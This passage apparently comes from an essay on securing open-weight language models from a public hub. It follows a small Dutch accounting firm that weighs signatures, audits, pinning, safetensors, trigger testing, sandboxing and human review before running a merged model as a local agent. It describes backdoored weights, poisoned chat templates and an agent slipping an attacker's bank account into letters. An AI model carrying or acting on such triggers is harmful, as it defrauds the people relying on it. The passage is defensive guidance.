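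A hub could go further and require uploaders to prove their identity or pay for an audit. Large companies would hardly notice the cost, but the hobbyist behind Heron-Dutch might stop publishing. Some contributors also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Independent developers account for a large share of downloads, so users could lose a lot. Identity checks also wouldn't stop an attacker who steals a verified account.

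A hub could get most of the benefit without knowing anyone's legal name. It could ask for a signature from a key that belongs to a pseudonym, weights in safetensors, and a complete recipe for every merge. It could also pay for audits itself, starting with the most popular models. Downloads are so concentrated that auditing about 49,000 repositories would cover nearly all use. If attackers faked a model's popularity, it would be audited sooner. But this plan would miss a model aimed at a few victims, and it wouldn't protect the first people to download a new model.

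### A decision for a small company

Suppose an accounting firm in Arnhem with eight employees wants to use Heron-GGUF as an agent that reads clients' files on the firm's own computer and drafts letters in Dutch. As before, only the laboratory and the university group sign their models.

If the firm put origin first, it would download the signed parents in safetensors, pin their commits, and do the merging and quantizing itself instead of using the finished file. That leaves Heron-Base and Heron-Med, but Heron-Med's licence forbids commercial use and accountants don't need a medical model, so the firm would end up with Heron-Base alone. If the model's Dutch were poor, the firm could fine-tune it on text it had chosen, though it would need someone who knows how.

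Inspection would let the firm consider Heron-Dutch despite the missing signature. The firm would read the chat template, then test the finished model with that template in place. The tests should include many client names and places, and dates in future years. The firm could also run a few hundred ordinary requests at high temperature and look for commands that nobody asked for.

To contain the agent, the firm would block it from the network. This would barely limit the agent, because the model runs locally and everything it needs is in the files. The agent would get a read-only copy of one client's folder and could write only to a folder for drafts. An employee would read each letter before sending it.

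| Step | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pin a revision | Later changes to the files, including by a new owner of the account name | Anything harmful already in that revision |
| Accept only safetensors | Code inside the weight files | Backdoors in the weights, poisoned templates, and Python files in the repository |
| Rebuild the merge from signed parents | Undeclared components and changes by the uploader | Flaws in the parents, including any from an insider at the signer |
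| Test the finished model | General faults and triggers that the tests happen to include | Any other trigger |
| Cut off network access | Theft of data over the network and downloads of further malware | Harmful letters |

The firm should probably start by restricting network access, because that limits the damage whatever is wrong with the model. Pinning takes one line of code, and making its own GGUF file would take the firm perhaps an afternoon. If the firm takes these steps and Heron-Dutch passes the tests, the model looks like an acceptable risk.

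The worst remaining threat may be a payment reminder that contains an attacker's bank account number. A tired employee could easily miss that, but a short program can compare every account number in a draft with the firm's records. If the firm later wanted the agent to send letters by itself, it would lose the employee's review and have to restore some network access. It should then replace Heron-Dutch with a model whose maker it can identify, even if that model writes slightly worse Dutch.
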